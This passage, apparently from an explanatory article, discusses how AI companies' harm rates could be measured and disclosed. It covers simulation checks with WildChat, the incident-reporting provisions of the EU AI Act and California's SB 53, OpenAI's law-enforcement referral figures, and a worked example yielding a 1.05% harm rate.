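An error of a factor of three is large, but the range from reports alone was far wider. The same kind of model graded both sets of replies, so any consistent grading mistakes would affect both rates, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. WildChat's users also knew that their conversations would become public, which probably discouraged some of the most sensitive requests. Outsiders can repeat the simulation, but only OpenAI can check it against private traffic.

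### What incident-reporting laws ask for

Laws could require companies to disclose the missing numbers, but incident-reporting laws mostly require reports of individual serious incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the underlying rules for high-risk systems. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, generally also within 15 days.

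These provisions produce counts of known, severe events. Neither requires a company to state how many outputs its system produced or to check a random sample of them. In April 2026, Santoro noted that New York and Colorado were among the states adopting their own reporting requirements. He also noted that the EU's provisions, the OECD's planned common framework and US rules for medical devices had not solved the problem of the missing total. He argues that in health care, the total should be broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment, because an average can hide a high rate of harm in one group.

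Voluntary disclosures often have the same gap. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). It gave no baseline for judging that number, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Even with a baseline, referrals would measure how often OpenAI decided to contact the police, not how often ChatGPT produced something harmful. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027.

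A company could disclose its harm rate without releasing any conversations. The provider in the running example could publish its definition of harm and five numbers: 10 million conversations, 50,000 reports, 5,000 confirmed cases, 20,000 random checks of unreported conversations, and 200 harmful conversations found by those checks. Anyone could then calculate the rate of 1.05% and its margin of error. Readers would still have to trust that the sample was random and the verdicts were sound, so a regulator might ask an independent auditor to draw the sample and recheck some verdicts under a duty of confidentiality.
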